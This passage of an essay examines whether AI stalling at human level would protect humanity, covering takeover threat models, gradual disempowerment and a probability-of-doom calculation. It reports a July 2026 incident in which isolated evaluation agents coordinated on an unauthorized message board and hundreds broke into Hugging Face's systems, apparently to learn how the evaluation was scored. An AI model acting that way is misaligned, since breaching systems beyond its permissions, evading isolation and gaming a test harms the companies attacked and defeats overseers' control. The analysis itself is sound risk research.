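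The growth rate is less certain. A stall would probably discourage investors, many of whom are paying for better models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of running a given AI at least fourfold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, with AI's cognitive labor growing 25-fold a year. It multiplies tenfold growth in effective computing power for training by 2.5-fold growth in computing power for running models. Some of the 25-fold growth comes from training better models, so growth would be slower in a stall.

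| Growth per year | What it represents | 1,000 workers become, after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04-fold | The fastest likely growth in human researchers | About 1,200 |
| 4-fold | Cheaper running costs, with flat spending | About 1 million |
| 10-fold | Present growth in effective compute | 100 million |
| 25-fold | The estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | About 9.8 billion |

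Falling costs would also give more people access to the same systems. If costs fell fourfold each year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A stall would not prevent this. A dangerous project that only a large company could afford at first might later be cheap enough for a terrorist group, unless developers and governments found ways to control access.

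AI that stalls at human level might still reach superintelligence through numbers, because a group of AIs can count as a superintelligence even if no single copy is cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of AGI systems, each running far faster than a human, would amount to superintelligence. They leave open which tasks such groups could do. A million workers can test a million chemical compounds quickly because each test is separate, but they can speed up a long chain of reasoning much less when every step depends on the one before.

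None of this shows that the copies would threaten anyone. For that, people would have to give them important powers, enough of the copies would need goals that conflict with human survival or freedom, and those copies would have to win the conflict. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that control can fail even if AI does not surpass people in every field, because a limited system can have large effects when many organizations use it or connect it to important decisions. They also argue that severe disruption is much easier to establish than extinction. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so an argument for extinction has to explain why nobody could intervene, adapt or survive.

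### Why they might fail to take over

The world already contains about eight billion human-level intelligences, and none has conquered it, though many have wanted to. A conqueror needs soldiers, factories and food, and other people resist. So human-level ability is clearly not enough for one agent to take over. The comparison is weaker for a million AI copies that work around the clock and share what they learn, since no human group has had those advantages. Even so, the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks those advantages would be enough.

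Copies of one model may also be less formidable than an equal number of people. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human groups mainly to division of labor and the diversity of their members. Copies can divide work, but they tend to have the same blind spots. If one copy overlooks a flaw in a plan, the others may overlook it too, and a defense that works against one may work against all of them.

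Shared weaknesses are also dangerous even if no AI wants to cause harm. Suppose a hundred electricity companies each rely on an AI with a 1% chance of failing badly in some unusual situation. If the systems fail independently, the companies should expect about one failure, which the others can help to cover. If all hundred use the same model and it fails everywhere or nowhere, there is a 1% chance that every company fails at once.

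Coordination gets harder as groups grow. A thousand agents form about 500,000 pairs, and 100 million form about five million billion, so most pairs could never consult directly. The agents would need managers, rules and ways to detect false information, as human organizations do. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups could handle this better than people, because they communicate much faster and a central system could in principle exchange messages with every member. But they also warn that false beliefs could spread quickly through such a group. Nobody has measured how well AI groups perform near this size.

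Any AI also depends on people for now. Human workers repair power lines, deliver fuel and build the factories that make chips. An AI that destroyed humanity before robots could replace those workers would soon lose the machines it runs on. The danger therefore depends heavily on physical skill, which AGI need not have. But people can also come to depend on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that once hospitals, banks and suppliers rely on an AI, switching it off may do so much damage that the people with authority to do it hesitate. Spare systems and staff who still know how to do the work would reduce that damage.

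People could resist human-level AI more effectively than they could resist superintelligence. In *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne explain that countries keep the peace partly because each fears the damage others could do, and that this deterrence requires roughly comparable power. People may have no way to deter a superintelligence, but they could threaten human-level AI with real losses, especially while they controlled its electricity. They could also use other AI systems against it.

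A hostile AI might also strike too early. If it expects a rival with different goals to overtake it soon, it may prefer a poor chance of success now to none later. A failed attempt would alert people to the danger and let them study what had gone wrong. But a lasting stall weakens this argument, because a hostile AI has less reason to hurry when no stronger model is on the way. Meanwhile, its copies grow in number and people rely on them more each year.

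Together, these points make a sudden takeover by human-level AI look unlikely, at least while robots are not very capable and AI controls little. They are much less reassuring about a world that has depended on such systems for fifty years.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In one incident, large numbers of AI agents acted together without instructions to do so. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

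This is good evidence that hundreds of agents can coordinate without anyone designing them to. Separation failed here, which counts against the idea that people can keep copies harmless just by giving each one a separate task. The agents were not AGI, so this kind of coordination doesn't require human-level ability in every area. Genewein and colleagues describe a broader pattern in which groups with a goal, an automatic scorer and plenty of computing power regularly begin to coordinate and look for other methods when ordinary ones fail.

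The incident is much weaker evidence of a threat to human survival. The evaluation called for hacking skills, so the agents were already working on problems similar to the attack they ended up carrying out. They were trying to get information about a test, and METR's account does not suggest that they were trying to gain lasting power or harm people. Breaking into one company's computers is also far easier than defeating governments that control armies and power stations. The agents did not have to supply their own electricity or keep control of anything after people noticed.

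The break-in is some evidence about whether accidents lead to bans. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and California sued the company in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Neither response stopped companies from developing more capable AI. An accident that kills nobody may be too small to overcome the obstacles to a ban.

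### Harm that builds up slowly

Human-level AI might not need to win a fight to be dangerous. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which strike all at once, from accumulative risks, which build up over time. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues give nuclear holocaust as an example of a decisive risk and financial crises as an example of an accumulative one. The two can combine, for instance if AI systems gather power over decades and then use it suddenly.

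Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slow route to permanent disempowerment. People hand important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence over those decisions, and finally lose any realistic way to take them back. For example, a tax office might let AI decide appeals while its staff keep the right to overrule it. Twenty years later, the staff who understood the rules have retired and the law has grown too complicated for anyone else to follow, so nobody can judge when to overrule the AI. The harm would be limited if this happened in one tax office, but if it also happened in courts, banks, armies and legislatures, people could lose control of their future even if AI never attacked them.

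Delegating work to AI becomes dangerous when no one is left who understands the systems and can change them. Many people already depend on aircraft, medicines and electricity networks that they don't understand but that specialists understand and can change. A country could guard against losing such specialists by keeping trained staff, using several different systems, and regularly practicing work without AI. These precautions cost money every year, and many organizations will probably skip them because their competitors can save money by doing so.

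Accumulating harm is also hard to regulate. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, one of the critics, considers the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. If a hundred successive uses of AI each added a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 39%, but a regulator who judged each use separately could approve them all because no single one would look alarming.

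Vredenburgh also worries about a future in which people survive with an unacceptably low standard of living. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition of existential risk leaves this out, but doubt that such a future would last. If competition for resources led AI to push people down to bare subsistence, they ask, why wouldn't it push them below subsistence, and so to extinction? One possible answer is that people would keep enough political or economic power to protect a minimum, but not enough to get more.

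### What a plateau has to rule out

As Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define it, a technical plateau rules out every AI able to destroy humanity, so slow harm matters to the stall objection. In their replies, they say that if fairly weak AI drove humanity extinct over hundreds of years, there would have been no plateau in their sense, since the AI was evidently powerful enough. A stall at human level therefore counts as a plateau only if human-level AI could not destroy humanity, in any number or over any length of time they consider.

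This makes the stall a weaker defense than it sounds. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI stalls permanently at human level, and a 60% chance that AI at that level could never destroy humanity. The stall then contributes only 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% to the chance of a technical plateau. In the other 20%, AI stalls but the first premise is still true.

To estimate the probability of doom, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne multiply the chances that their four survival stories fail:

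P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Each chance assumes that the earlier stories have failed. The philosophers calculate the result for five imaginary people. The last column below sets the chance of a technical plateau to 50% for everyone and leaves the other chances unchanged.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom | Doom with a 50% technical plateau |
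| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 36.5% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 25.2% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Raising the chance of a plateau from 10% to 50% cuts the first factor from 0.9 to 0.5, which lowers the final result by 44%, whatever the other three factors are. The pessimist's result is still above one in three. To get it below 5% by changing only this factor, the pessimist would have to be 93% sure of a technical plateau, while the alignment fan would need to be only 79% sure. So how much the prospect of a stall should reassure someone depends heavily on how much they trust the other protections.

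Late arrival barely changes the chance of a technical plateau over a few thousand years, but it could raise the chances of the other three stories. If a delay raised each of the alignment fan's other chances by ten percentage points, the chance of doom would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12.6%, nearly as low as with a 50% chance of a plateau. A well-used delay can therefore reduce the risk about as much as a good chance of a stall, even though it refutes neither premise.

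### Dung's objection to the calculation

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four survival stories may not cover every way humanity could survive. His main example is a world with many superhuman AIs, in which those with safe goals restrain the dangerous ones. Oversight is the closest of the four stories, but in it people detect and disable the dangerous AIs. If the list leaves out any routes to survival, multiplying the four failure probabilities gives only an upper bound on the probability of doom. Dung suggests combining this calculation with more direct estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which might provide a lower bound.

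Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle and are happy to add a fifth story, but they doubt that it would lower the estimate much. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate the chance of each. There could be some other reason, but if the friend doesn't come, the cause was probably on your list. Similarly, they think their stories cover most of the plausible ways to survive, especially if oversight includes using AI to control other AI.

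The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest. People know the usual reasons friends miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI. Still, an omitted story would change the result much only if it were quite likely. One with a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed would lower the pessimist's estimate from 65.6% to 52.5%.

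The result is also an upper bound only if the four estimates are right. Someone who gives alignment a 50% chance when the true chance is 20% will get an answer that is too low, and an extra survival story may not offset that error. Dung's point corrects a possible error whose direction is known, but the estimates could be too high or too low.

His example is especially relevant to a stall because, if no AI could rise far above human level, it would be harder for one system to overpower all the others, and people could more easily use trustworthy AIs to restrain hostile ones. But Cappelen and colleagues give reasons why a mixed population might not be safe. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining, the hostile ones might find it easier to destroy humanity than the others find it to protect us, and making an AI safe might make it less capable. A stall would probably reduce the disadvantage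 of safe AIs by limiting how far any AI could pull ahead. It would do less to make protecting humanity easier, since a weapon that kills very large numbers of people can be easier to build than a defense against it.
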